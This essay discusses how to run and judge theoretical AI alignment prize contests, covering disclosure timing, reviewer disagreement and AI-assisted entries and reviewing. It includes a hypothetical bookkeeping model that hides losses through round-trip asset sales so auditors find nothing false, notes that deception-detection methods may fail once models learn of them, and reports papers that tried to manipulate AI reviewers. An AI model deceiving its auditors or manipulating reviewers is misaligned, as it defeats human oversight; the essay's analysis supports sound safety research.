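Mathematicians have tried a more organised version of the same practice. Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project in 2009, inviting anyone to help prove a theorem by commenting on his blog. He wanted people to post small, unfinished thoughts instead of going away to work them out.

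The eighth project, led by Terence Tao, began in June 2013. A few weeks earlier, Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had previously proved any finite limit. His proof uses patterns of numbers such as 0, 2, 6. Adding 5 to each gives 5, 7 and 11, which are all prime. The pattern 0, 2, 4 is useless because one of the three resulting numbers is always a multiple of 3. Zhang showed that for any usable pattern of 3.5 million numbers, infinitely many choices of the added number give at least two primes. Those two primes can't be further apart than the pattern is wide, so a narrower pattern gives a smaller limit on the gap.

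This let the participants divide the work into three parts. Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and others strengthened Zhang's estimate of how evenly primes are spread. A second group used the stronger estimate to reduce how many numbers a pattern needed. Andrew Sutherland and others used computers to search for the narrowest pattern of that size. An improvement in any part soon lowered the limit on the gap, so everyone could see the progress.

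| Date | Proven limit on the gap | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Yitang Zhang |
| 30 May 2013 | 59,470,640 | Scott Morrison, on a blog |
| July 2013 | 4,680 | Polymath8 |
| November 2013 | 600 | James Maynard |
| April 2014 | 246 | Polymath8, now with Maynard |

Anyone could join, but about a dozen people did most of the work on the limit of 4,680, and most were professional mathematicians. By then they needed a pattern of only 632 numbers.

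Maynard, a young researcher, got his result working alone outside the project. His method didn't need Zhang's main estimate, the part that Polymath8 had worked hardest to improve. Tao independently found much the same idea at about the same time. Maynard then joined the project, and the group reduced the pattern to 50 numbers and the gap to 246. Open collaboration was very good at improving a method that already worked, but the largest idea after Zhang's came from people working separately.

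Other Polymath projects stalled because their problems didn't divide up this way. Polymath5, which began in 2010, tried to prove Erdős's conjecture that for any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s and any limit, there is some step $d$ for which the running total of the terms in positions $d$, $2d$, $3d$ and so on eventually exceeds that limit in absolute value. The participants found useful partial results but had no numerical measure of how close they were to a proof. Without frequent signs of progress, people drifted away, and newcomers had to catch up on a very long discussion.

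Polymath5's unfinished work later helped solve the problem. In 2015 a reader's comment on Tao's blog suggested a connection between the problem and some new research, and Tao soon found a proof that used a step Polymath5 had published years earlier. An alignment contest that ends without a solution could also help later researchers if its organiser publishes the partial results in a form a newcomer can follow.

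### An experiment on early disclosure

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested the effect of disclosure directly in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*. They ran a programming contest on a problem in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, and divided 733 people into matched groups that worked separately. One set of rules let participants see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, while another kept solutions secret until the end.

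Fewer people took part under open disclosure than under secrecy, and they put in less effort. They still performed better on average, because they concentrated on the approaches that already worked best. Participants working under secrecy tried a wider range of approaches, and the quality of their solutions varied more.

A simple example shows why both effects could occur. Suppose ten teams work separately on ten approaches, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough is $1-0.95^{10}$, about 40 per cent. Then suppose the organiser publishes the best early entry and eight teams switch to improving it. If each cuts the entry's remaining error by 10 per cent, the error falls to $0.9^8$ of its original size, about 43 per cent. But only two teams are still exploring other approaches, so the chance of a breakthrough drops to about 10 per cent.

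Early disclosure is therefore more attractive when the organiser needs a reliable improvement soon. Theoretical alignment is usually closer to the case where one exceptional idea would be worth more than many good ones, which makes secrecy more attractive.

The experiment may understate the danger for alignment. A program scored the bioinformatics entries, so participants knew which solution was worth copying. On a forum, readers may converge on an idea because its author is famous or its explanation is clear.

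### What White-Box entrants kept to themselves

The first prize round of the White-Box Estimation Challenge provides a less controlled test. A program scored estimates of neural networks' average outputs, and a public ranking showed the scores but not the methods. Entrants could publish their methods whenever they liked. Most of the evidence about what they did comes from the entrants.

In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry reports that twenty of the 311 entrants published their findings. Another participant, amalgonim, reported scanning 1,405 graded submissions and finding 864 (61 per cent) that scored better than amalgonim's own, nearly all of them undocumented. A team could submit 50 entries a day, and many entries must have been small variations on one program, so the 864 submissions don't represent 864 separate undocumented methods.

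jamesrahenry's explanation is that a prize for scores rewards people for keeping quiet, while a prize for ideas rewards them for explaining. Phase 1 offered four times as much for scores as for the best idea. The rules also gave people little reason to publish early, because the Alignment Research Center's guidelines allowed an extra week for writing after the scoring closed. Entrants could send their write-ups privately, although public ones could also win a community prize. AIcrowd put the typical community prize at $500 to $5,000, so the most generous would equal the third prize for scores.

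The people who did share helped others a lot. keenanpepper published two datasets, one with the average outputs of 500,000 random networks and another with much more detailed statistics for 10,000. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, keenanpepper recommended the smaller set for testing how much perfecting one part of a method would help. An entrant replaces that part's estimates with the true values and checks how far the final error falls. If it barely falls, nobody needs to spend weeks improving that part. Other participants thanked keenanpepper in the replies, and one had used the data for these tests.

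keenanpepper also asked whether analytical methods lose to sampling because networks are too narrow or too deep. jamesrahenry answered in the same discussion with the comparison of many network shapes, which found that width mattered more.

Publishing failures helped too, because it let others find the mistake behind some of them. Several entrants reported that a standard correction for values that don't follow a bell curve made their final estimates worse. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that amalgonim, drawing on jamesrahenry's earlier write-up, traced several of these failures to a wrong sign in the usual formula. With the right sign and exact inputs, the correction reduced the error about tenfold.

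Team SOX shared a way of sorting a network's neurons into always off, always on and uncertain, so that a program can devote most of its computing to the uncertain ones. The entrant pranay212 combined this with a fixed set of evenly spread inputs, and credited SOX in *My Approach Write-Up for the submission 327651*. The resulting error was 29 per cent lower than SOX's. jamesrahenry called the entry the first published one built largely from other teams' published parts.

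### The same construction, several times

Teams duplicated each other's work despite secrecy. skye_nygaard (*Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling*) and konstantin_baltsat (*Public #16 → #40 despite a better score*) independently built the same set of 66,048 fixed inputs. By the time jamesrahenry updated the census on 18 August, four teams had built it in full.

Entrants also duplicated some of the theory. skye_nygaard had an AI produce a proof of the 0.02 per cent limit on how much any other fixed set with positive weights could improve the result, but warned that nobody had independently verified it. Another entrant, kaileh57, then published a proof of almost the same limit, with instructions for checking it.

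Each team could have saved time by reading the other's work first, but the repetition had some value. Team Puffi found that adding the last of the set's 129 groups of inputs cut the error by 19 per cent, while another entrant, ely2sh, measured an improvement of only about 1 per cent. With only one of these measurements, nobody would have known it needed checking. kaileh57's proof gave people a second reason to stop looking for better fixed inputs. An organiser who published everything immediately would lose most of these independent checks.

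The teams may have converged because they used the same tools. Both skye_nygaard and konstantin_baltsat relied heavily on language models, and *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that another entrant, Andrei Bulzan, suspected that models were steering people towards similar constructions. skye_nygaard also found that models were bad at switching from one line of research to another. But shared tools can't be the whole explanation. A reply below *Notes on the Problem (Phase 1)* points out that its author declared no use of language models and seems to have arrived at the same general approach without reading the others' work.

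If the models are partly responsible, secrecy may protect variety less than it did in Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment. Ten people who keep their work from each other but ask the same model for ideas are not searching independently. An organiser could ask entrants which models they used and check whether users of the same model submitted similar ideas.

Phase 1 can't show whether open disclosure would have produced even more duplication, because AIcrowd didn't assign people to different rules. No one knows how varied the unpublished methods were, either, and the best of them may have been quite different from anything in the census.

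### Publishing in the middle of a contest

A clearer example of early disclosure came in Phase 2, when a one-person team in roughly tenth place published its whole method about five weeks before the deadline. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo explained that the team had no hope of catching the leaders and wanted the work to be useful while the contest was still running. The post included free code, a breakdown of how the program used its computing power, and 25 ideas that hadn't worked, with a measurement for each. The program scored about 70 times better than one of ARC's example programs and, by 504aldo's estimate, more than 200 times better than plain sampling.

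In the replies, one participant reported seeing 13 exact copies under other people's accounts, and 504aldo was delighted. The same participant wrote that the post had helped them get unstuck.

Another participant tested 504aldo's claim that, in each layer, one complicated set of statistics was nearly a fixed multiple of a simpler set. This relationship held almost perfectly in the first layer of the participant's own program but had nearly disappeared by the last. 504aldo and the participant had measured different quantities. While checking this, 504aldo found that the post had confused two versions of the result, and corrected the error, crediting the participant.

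A third participant, ranked around 80th, adapted the published program and changed one setting that controlled how far it divided its calculations into smaller ones. Its score improved by 3.5 per cent with no loss of accuracy, which the participant said was worth fourteen places. 504aldo had not found this improvement when studying how much computation was needed, but the participant credited that study with showing where to look.

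All three used or tested the same general approach. Meanwhile, the leaders' programs were more accurate and used less computing, and 504aldo couldn't work out how. This resembles Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, where disclosure helped people improve a known method. It doesn't prove that anyone abandoned a more original idea to copy 504aldo, but the 13 people who submitted the same program explored little with those entries.

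504aldo had little to lose by publishing early because only the top three scores would win money. Someone in third place would have risked $10,000, since a rival could copy their method, improve it slightly and overtake them. An organiser who wants the best entrants to publish early has to compensate them for that risk.

### Sharing the credit

Early publication also makes it harder to decide who deserves a prize. The ELK winner who asked ARC to give Scott Viteri a quarter of a retroactive prize had read an earlier comment by Viteri, and estimated that they would have been half as likely to have the idea without it. They later wrote that they believed ARC had paid him.

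The quarter comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves together. It considers every order in which the contributors could arrive and averages what each one adds. Let $q$ be the chance that the winner would have had the idea without Viteri's comment, compared with their chance after reading it. If the comment comes first, it achieves nothing by itself. If it comes second, it raises the chance from $q$ to 1. Viteri's share is therefore

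$$\frac{0+(1-q)}{2}=\frac{1-q}{2},$$

which is one quarter when $q$ is one half. Even if the winner could never have had the idea without the comment, Viteri's share would be only half, because the comment also needed someone to develop it.

Viteri's share depends on who counts as a contributor. Neither he nor the winner could have entered without ARC's report on the problem. If ARC is a third contributor, Viteri's comment adds something only when it comes after both the winner and the report, which happens in a third of the possible orders. His share then falls to $\tfrac13\times\tfrac12$, or one sixth. The estimate of $q$ is also a guess by the winner, who had money at stake but was arguing for a smaller payment.

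The rule can help a generous winner decide how much of a prize to share, though it would be a poor way to settle disputes. An organiser could make sharing more common by asking every entrant which comments, posts or conversations influenced them, and by promising to pay part of any prize to the people they name.

Polymath avoids the problem by publishing under one name, D.H.J. Polymath. This suits an established professor better than a young researcher who needs to show an employer what they did. konstantin_baltsat's write-up is a better model for prizes. In one section, konstantin_baltsat lists the ideas SOX had already published and then claims a narrower contribution. Judges can check such a statement more easily than they can reconstruct an idea's history from hundreds of comments.

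### The case for keeping work private

In November 2018 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most of its new research private. Its researchers would publish a result only after deciding that there was a good reason to do so.

Soares worried that a better understanding of intelligence would help people build powerful AI sooner as well as make it safer. For example, someone studying why models learn the wrong goals might discover a much cheaper way to train them. Developers could use that discovery immediately, while the safety research might take another ten years. Researchers can keep a result private and publish it later, but they can't undo publication.

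He also thought privacy would help researchers concentrate. If they expected to publish, they might avoid thinking about ideas that could be dangerous to share, or spend months explaining early work to outsiders. This part of the argument applies even to harmless research.

In its *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that its private research had made too little progress and that it was looking for a different strategy. From late 2021, its researchers published long discussions with people who disagreed with them. By January 2024, MIRI was prioritizing policy and public communication over technical research.

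Outsiders know little about what MIRI tried, so they can't tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure. The problem may simply have been too hard. Outsiders also can't learn from the failed attempts, whereas anyone in the White-Box Challenge could read about 504aldo's 25 dead ends and avoid repeating them.

Larks, who wrote yearly reviews of AI safety organisations for donors, complained that MIRI's secrecy left little evidence for judging its research. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI employee, wrote in 2021 that secrecy among colleagues had made it harder for them to know what others were doing. An organisation loses much of the benefit of employing researchers together if they can't discuss their work, even if it has good reasons to keep results from the public.

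In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan suggested publishing work widely if it has little potential to make AI more powerful, and first showing riskier work to a few trusted people. This compromise suits a contest better than a general rule of secrecy. Most entries won't help developers build stronger models, and an organiser who hides them all loses the chance for a stranger to find a flaw or a fix.

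Publishing a proposal for catching deceptive models poses a different problem, because future models may learn about it from their training data. If the method stops working once a model knows about it, publication could do real harm. Relying on secrecy is also a serious weakness in the method, since a capable model might work out the test for itself. Judges should ask entrants whether their method relies on secrecy before deciding what to publish.

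### Choosing when to publish entries

An organiser who wants quick improvements to a known method can publish each entry as it arrives. The publication date then gives the entrant some protection against later claims to the same idea. But the organiser has to stop people from winning with copies, perhaps by paying only for the improvement over the best published version. Under that rule, the 13 exact copies of 504aldo's program would earn nothing, while the person who made it 3.5 per cent better would earn a little.

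Leading entrants may still prefer to wait unless publishing early pays. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes one way to address this. Partway through its competition, ARC Prize (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center) pays leading teams that release their solutions as open source. ARC Prize describes one of the first winners as a spiritual successor to the program that won an earlier preview contest, so people were already reusing published work.

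If variety matters more, the organiser can keep entries sealed until the deadline. ARC planned to release its summaries of the ELK proposals only after the contest closed, although it could publish a popular idea sooner, along with a counterexample. With entries sealed, people may spend weeks on an approach that someone else has already shown to fail. The organiser can reduce this waste by publishing counterexamples during the contest while keeping the proposals private.

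A two-stage contest could get much of the benefit of both approaches. Entrants would first submit sealed proposals, and the organiser would pay for the best ones before entrants saw each other's work. The organiser would then publish all the entries that were safe to share and offer the rest of the money for repairs, combinations and counterexamples. Something like this happened by accident in work on prime gaps, when Maynard developed his method alone and Polymath8 then helped him lower the bound on the gap from 600 to 246.

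The second stage should last long enough for people to read what the first produced. If an organiser releases 200 proposals and allows two weeks for improvements, most people will read only the few by people whose names they recognise. It would be better to allow several months and pay a small amount to anyone who writes a clear summary of a group of similar entries. jamesrahenry wrote such a summary for the White-Box Challenge without any guarantee of being paid, and several entrants replied with corrections or new results.

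## Reading and ranking the entries

An organiser who publishes 200 proposals can leave some of the reading to the public, but judges still have to choose the winners. They usually have a few weeks to find the good entries among many more that are weak or familiar. Reviewers for academic conferences do the same job on a much larger scale, and tests of their reviewing show that careful readers often disagree.

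### How often reviewers disagree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

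In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the committees in the 2021 experiment disagreed on 23 per cent of the 882 papers. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35 per cent. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The winner of a large first prize may therefore depend heavily on who is judging. Several equal prizes would reduce the effect of luck, and judges who can't decide which of two entries is better could split the money between the two entries.

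*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores, rather than a second committee, to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The estimate was 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no clear trend from 2017 to 2025, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The true figure may be higher. When Huang compared the method with the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9 per cent, whereas the committees had disagreed on 26.6 per cent of papers, excluding withdrawn ones.

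To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence divided the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{i,j}=f_i+b_j+\epsilon_{i,j}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is overall, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. If every screener reads every entry, a contest can easily correct for generosity by subtracting each screener's average score, but shared judgement and personal opinion would still influence the scores almost equally.

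Judgments that reviewers share can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting their references. They also looked up citations seven years later and found that the scores of accepted papers did not predict which would be cited most, although rejected papers with higher scores tended to be cited more. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, but these results suggest that judges should be more confident about which entries they eliminate than about which they rank first.

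### Before anyone submits an entry

The organiser should first publish the approaches they already know and the counterexamples that defeat them, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did for its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). If the list is incomplete, the judges will write the same objection on one entry after another. By the third time, they should add the objection to the public list, but judge the entries they already have by the old list. To limit convergence on the listed approaches, the organiser could also reserve some money for entries that don't start from any of them.

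The next step is to set a format. The Alignment Research Center had ELK entrants copy a document template and share it so that the judges could ask questions in the margin. A good template would have one page for the main claim, the assumptions, the answer to each listed counterexample and the weakest point. It should also have a place to list the people, papers and AI tools that contributed.

STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, is stricter about writing. Under its 2027 *Call for Papers*, authors must present their main ideas in the first 10 to 12 pages, and the committee may reject a paper without a full review if readers would have to reconstruct those ideas themselves. A contest for newcomers should probably return an unclear entry once to be rewritten. A short format can also fail when entrants move the real argument into attachments, as Thornley did in the AI Alignment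 Awards. If the judges' notes are mostly about the attachments, the length limit is too tight.

Entrants benefit from learning early that they have misunderstood the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) planned to answer rough outlines with one of five kinds of reply, from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". One of them was that ARC couldn't easily understand the proposal. An entrant who has spent only an afternoon on an outline can still revise it after getting that reply. Feedback only helps if it comes quickly, and ARC warned that it might run out of time. An organiser whose replies start taking more than a week should announce that they have stopped giving feedback, so that nobody puts off work waiting for a reply.

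### Screening 200 entries

Suppose the contest gets 200 entries and two people spend 20 minutes on each. Screening takes

$$200\times2\times\tfrac13\approx133\text{ hours}.$$

If 40 entries reach the final and one judge spends four hours on each, that adds 160 hours, for a total of 293.

Suppose also that each screener wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good entries, and that their errors are independent. If either screener can reject an entry alone, the contest would lose 36 per cent of its good entries. If both must agree to reject an entry, it would lose $0.2\times0.2$, or 4 per cent.

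But this rule also lets more bad entries through. If 20 of the 200 entries are good, about 19 of them reach the final. To keep the final to 40 entries, the screeners can let through only about 21 of the 180 bad ones, so each screener can wrongly approve only about 6 per cent of them. With 70 finalists instead of 40, an organiser should expect the next stage to take 280 hours instead of 160.

The screeners' errors are often not independent, because the same feature of an entry can mislead both of them. Imagine that 80 of every 100 good entries use familiar terms and that each screener wrongly rejects 5 per cent of these. The other 20 come from outsiders with an unfamiliar vocabulary, and each screener wrongly rejects 80 per cent of them. The average error is still 20 per cent, but the chance that both screeners reject a good entry is

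$$0.8\times0.05^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.13.$$

The contest loses 13 per cent of its good entries, almost all of them from the outsiders it may have been meant to attract.

Agreement between readers can therefore be misleading. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues found 24 papers that one committee unanimously accepted and the other unanimously rejected. Agreement gives an organiser even less reassurance when the screeners talk before deciding or learned the subject from the same few people.

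Screeners may also be using the same AI model. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an estimate that 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. If two screeners paste an entry into the same chatbot, the result is closer to one reading than two. The organiser should ask screeners how they used AI and have them record their decisions separately.

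It also helps to require screeners to mark each rejection as either "defeated by a listed counterexample" or "could not follow." In the first case, the screener should name the counterexample so that another person can check the rejection in a few minutes. In the second, the entry should go to a third reader with a different background. If most rejections are of the second kind, the entry format or the choice of screeners is at fault.

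Checking a sample of rejected entries can easily miss the good ones. If eight of the 160 rejected entries are good, a random sample of ten will contain none of them about 60 per cent of the time. The organiser could instead hide a few strong entries from an earlier contest among the new ones, with some rewritten in unfamiliar terminology. If the screeners pass the familiar versions and reject the rewritten ones, they are judging entries by their vocabulary.

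### Four hours with a finalist

The judge should begin by writing a short summary of the entry and asking the author whether the summary is accurate. This takes a few minutes and may prevent the judge from criticizing a method the author never proposed.

Judges should spend most of the remaining time looking for a counterexample. A useful starting point from the Alignment Research Center is to suppose that the model does whatever gets the best score in training and ask whether this could still be bad. If it could, the author needs to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the method would work anyway. Judges can easily spend all four hours understanding a complicated entry, so their notes should describe at least one serious attempt to break it.

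For example, the company that wants an honest bookkeeping model has already published the counterexamples in which the auditor can't recognise a false entry or the explanation of it is too long to follow. A new contestant proposes dividing each long explanation among a thousand auditors, who each check one short piece. The judge looks for an explanation that can't be divided this way and doesn't find one.

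But the contestant includes a case where the method fails. The bookkeeping model sells some worthless assets to an outside firm at their original price the day before the annual accounts close, then buys them back a week later. The accounts don't show the loss, but every entry correctly records a real transaction, so the auditors find nothing false and the model gets the same score as an honest one.

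The judge objects that an auditor would notice the same assets coming back. The author replies that the model could use several firms and mix the assets with others, so that no pair of transactions would look suspicious. This reply is fair because it shows that a version of the original counterexample meets the objection. If the author had instead added a new auditing model to rescue the method, the judge would be judging a different proposal. A reply that introduces parts missing from the original entry belongs in a later round.

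Authors need a specific objection to answer. NeurIPS gave authors a week to respond to their first reviews, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found 50 papers whose authors replied only to whichever of their two committees had given the higher average score. If judges send a low score without an objection, many authors will probably give up, including some who could have corrected a misunderstanding.

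Judges should also write down their scores before discussing an entry with each other. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 afterwards. Huang cites a study of ICLR in which disagreement among a paper's own reviewers fell by 9 or 10 per cent after the authors had replied. The conferences are different, but the two results suggest that discussion can make a group of judges agree more with each other without making its decision much more reproducible. Discussion is still useful for checking facts, because some of the disagreements in 2021 arose when one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

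### A rubric for entries that fail

A single mark for quality hides the reason for a disagreement. One judge may think an entry is wrong while another thinks it is right but unimportant, and both may give it five out of ten. Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer criteria for the different qualities of a paper. A short rubric for theoretical alignment could look like this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
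| **Correctness** | The main claim fails | Part of the claim holds | It holds apart from a gap that looks fixable | It survives a serious attempt to break it |
| **Novelty** | Already on the published list | A new detail of a listed idea | New to the judges | Still new after a literature search |
| **Importance** | Matters only to this entry | Affects one listed approach | Affects several listed approaches | Changes how the judges would state the problem |
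| **Clarity** | Judges can't tell what it claims | Clear only after questions | Clear to a specialist | Clear to a newcomer |

Judges should score each claim in an entry separately. As a complete solution, the method with a thousand auditors gets 0 for correctness. The author's counterexample gets 3, because it survived the judge's objection. It gets 2 for novelty, because no judge had seen it before but nobody has yet searched the literature. It gets 3 for importance, because it defeats every method that rewards finding false entries and shows that the company should have asked for accounts that give a true picture as a whole. The writing was confusing until the author answered questions, so clarity gets 1.

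The total is 9 out of 12. A well-written essay that explains one of the listed counterexamples might get 3 for correctness, 0 for novelty, 2 for importance and 3 for clarity, a total of 8. That is only one point less, although the essay contains nothing new, and a judge with a stronger dislike of bad writing might rank it first.

Adding the scores is therefore a poor way to rank entries. The judges could require a correctness score of at least 2 and then rank the remaining entries by novelty multiplied by importance, using clarity only to break ties. The counterexample would get $2\times3=6$ and the essay $0\times2=0$. An organiser who also wants to teach people the subject could offer a separate prize for clear explanations.

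ARC Prize weights its criteria equally. ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* gives up to five points each for accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty, and reserves a $375,000 pool for papers that score above 4.5. If the final score is the average, a paper with no points for accuracy and full marks for everything else gets only

$$\frac{0+5\times5}{6}\approx4.17.$$

This makes sense for a contest that wants working programs, but in theoretical alignment it would exclude some of the most useful failures.

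Small differences in the final ranking will mean little. The judges should have a second person read and rank the ten or so entries closest to the prize threshold, without seeing the first judge's scores. If the two rankings look unrelated, the contest should pay those entries equally. The organiser should also check whether the judging standards drifted, as they did in the ELK contest.

### Explaining the awards

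Judges should explain their decisions to both winning and unsuccessful entrants. ARC Prize does not share its rubric scores with authors, which avoids disputes but does not tell unsuccessful entrants what to improve. The AI Alignment Awards published its judges' opinions of the winning entries, including their doubts, which helped readers understand what the prizes meant.

For most rejected entries, a one-sentence explanation is enough if it names the counterexample. Finalists should get a paragraph that separates what the judges found false from what they found unimportant, because only the first is a reason to abandon the idea. If judges can't write that paragraph without rereading the entry, they probably didn't have a clear reason for their decision. If several entrants point out the same factual mistake in the judges' explanations, the organiser should correct the award while money is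 still available.

With these extra steps, the illustrative budget becomes:

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 200 entries, two readers, 20 minutes each | 133 |
| First full reading | 40 finalists, four hours each | 160 |
| Authors' replies | 40 finalists, one hour each | 40 |
| Second full reading | 10 close decisions, four hours each | 40 |
| Short reasons | 160 rejected entries, five minutes each | 13 |
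| **Total** | | **386** |

This is nearly ten weeks of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, it would cost $38,600, or about 14 per cent of the prize money ARC awarded in the ELK contest. An organiser who can't afford this should shorten the contest or limit the number of entries before cutting the second reading.

### Entries written with AI

AI greatly reduces the work of producing an entry, but not the work people do to judge one. If the number of entries doubled to 400 but only the same 20 were good, the same screeners would pass about 63 finalists instead of 40. Screening and first readings would take about 520 hours instead of 293, an increase of 77 per cent.

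The Alignment Research Center (ARC) nevertheless encourages people to use language models in its White-Box Estimation Challenge, because it cares about the quality of an algorithm and not how the entrant got it. Entrants for the algorithmic prize have to disclose how much of the code and writing came from a model. If they aren't sure why their code works, they should label their explanation as guesswork. ARC suggests wording such as "the LLM gave this explanation, which we did not validate". If ARC notices a dubious claim that the entrant presents as fact, it will trust the rest less and may skip the entry.

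This is a good rule for busy judges because it penalizes an entrant less for saying "we don't know" than for making a confident mistake. It works less well against a false explanation that sounds right. ARC reduces this problem by requiring each write-up to describe exactly one submission that the scoring program has already run, so judges can compare the description with working code. A theoretical proposal has no such program, but its author could mark each important claim as checked by a person, checked by a proof assistant, or unchecked.

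ARC expects to read the write-ups of the highest-scoring submissions first and reward the one whose new mechanistic ideas improved most on known methods. This is quick, but it could delay reading entries like Team Puffi's sampling-free method, which was more informative than its low score suggested. Judges should also read at least a few low-scoring entries whose authors claim a new idea.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, its area or why anyone cares about it. For the 2027 conference, STOC limits each person to five submissions as an author. Authors must give their names, and their papers become public when they submit them. Everyone, including reviewers, may use language models but must disclose how they use them.

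Authors must also record a talk. In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the result. An AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its video did not arrive by 16 November 2026, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The previous two conferences had each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC now lists 1,665, so submissions doubled despite the rules, though nobody knows how many there would have been without them. The limit seems to matter to some people, since one name appears on five consecutive papers in the list. At 20 to 30 minutes each, videos for all 1,665 papers would last 555 to 833 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch them. Authors will hear the decisions on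 1 February 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the videos help.

For 2027, ICLR allows 20 papers per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. A prize for newcomers could also limit them to one or two entries, since few people have more than two good new ideas in a short contest. But it shouldn't allow established researchers ten times as many entries.

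The video rule suits a conference better than a prize. STOC needs speakers who can answer questions in front of an audience, whereas an alignment organiser mainly needs good ideas. A correct new counterexample found by an AI is still correct if the entrant can't explain it well. The organiser might reasonably award the prize for it and use a conversation to decide whether to offer the entrant a research job. Calls of 20 minutes with all 40 finalists would take only about 13 hours, and holding them after the scoring would keep the entries anonymous while the judges score them.

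### What happened in Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest shows how many submissions a contest can receive when most entrants use AI agents. Participants had ten minutes on eight powerful chips to train a small language model, and the model and its training code together could not exceed 16 megabytes. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks.

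Many submissions were small changes to the leading entries. This spread good techniques quickly, but it also spread mistakes. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. An organiser should announce invalid methods as promptly as good ones, ideally next to the scores they produced. A contest in theoretical alignment could have the same problem if agents copy an impressive proof that relies on a false assumption.

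On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions. It built an AI tool to flag new ones that people should check. For the main ranking, OpenAI still reproduced every record itself and confirmed that it had been a record at the time. Participants also built tools that helped less experienced people check whether their entries followed the rules before submitting them.

A separate track gave people a reason to try less conventional ideas. OpenAI judged it mainly on technical interest, and its three favourites weren't necessarily the three with the best scores. Half of the track's ranked entries still beat the basic model OpenAI supplied. Agents had made speculative ideas easy enough to try in a short contest, which is encouraging for organisers who worry that AI will produce only minor variations. But people had to choose to look for those ideas, because the main ranking did not reward them.

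### Letting AI read the entries

The largest test of AI reviewing took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its own review. It gave no scores or recommendations, and the conference kept all its human reviewers.

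In a survey on a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points better than human ones for finding technical errors, but 0.38 points worse for making too much of minor issues. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to notice, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative. Still, the results suggest that an AI is most useful as an extra reader whose weaknesses differ from those of human reviewers.

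Using an AI to decide which entries reach the final round is riskier. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference at which three models scored the submissions. Papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to human experts, who read 79 of them without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers had adjusted the AI's instructions until its scores matched those of human reviewers at ICLR as closely as possible. This puts the scores on a familiar scale, but it may also lead the AI to give high scores to the same kinds of paper as those reviewers did, including for bad reasons.

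The organisers caught two papers containing attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers. They also estimated that only 44 per cent of submissions were free of invented references. Programs are well suited to checking whether a reference exists, because a person can quickly confirm the result. It is much harder to confirm a program's judgement about whether an unfamiliar idea is promising.

An entry can fool an AI reviewer without hidden instructions. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that AI reviewers often recommended accepting fabricated papers, sometimes after pointing out signs of misconduct. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* also cites a study of 11,000 AI reviews in which the ratings were more positive, less varied and more overconfident than human ones. If all the scores are fairly high, they don't help much in cutting 200 entries to 40.

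Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025, and AI has since become far better at mathematics. Newer models should therefore find more errors in proofs, but they may still be unable to recognise an important new question. Entrants can also use them to write more persuasive bad entries.

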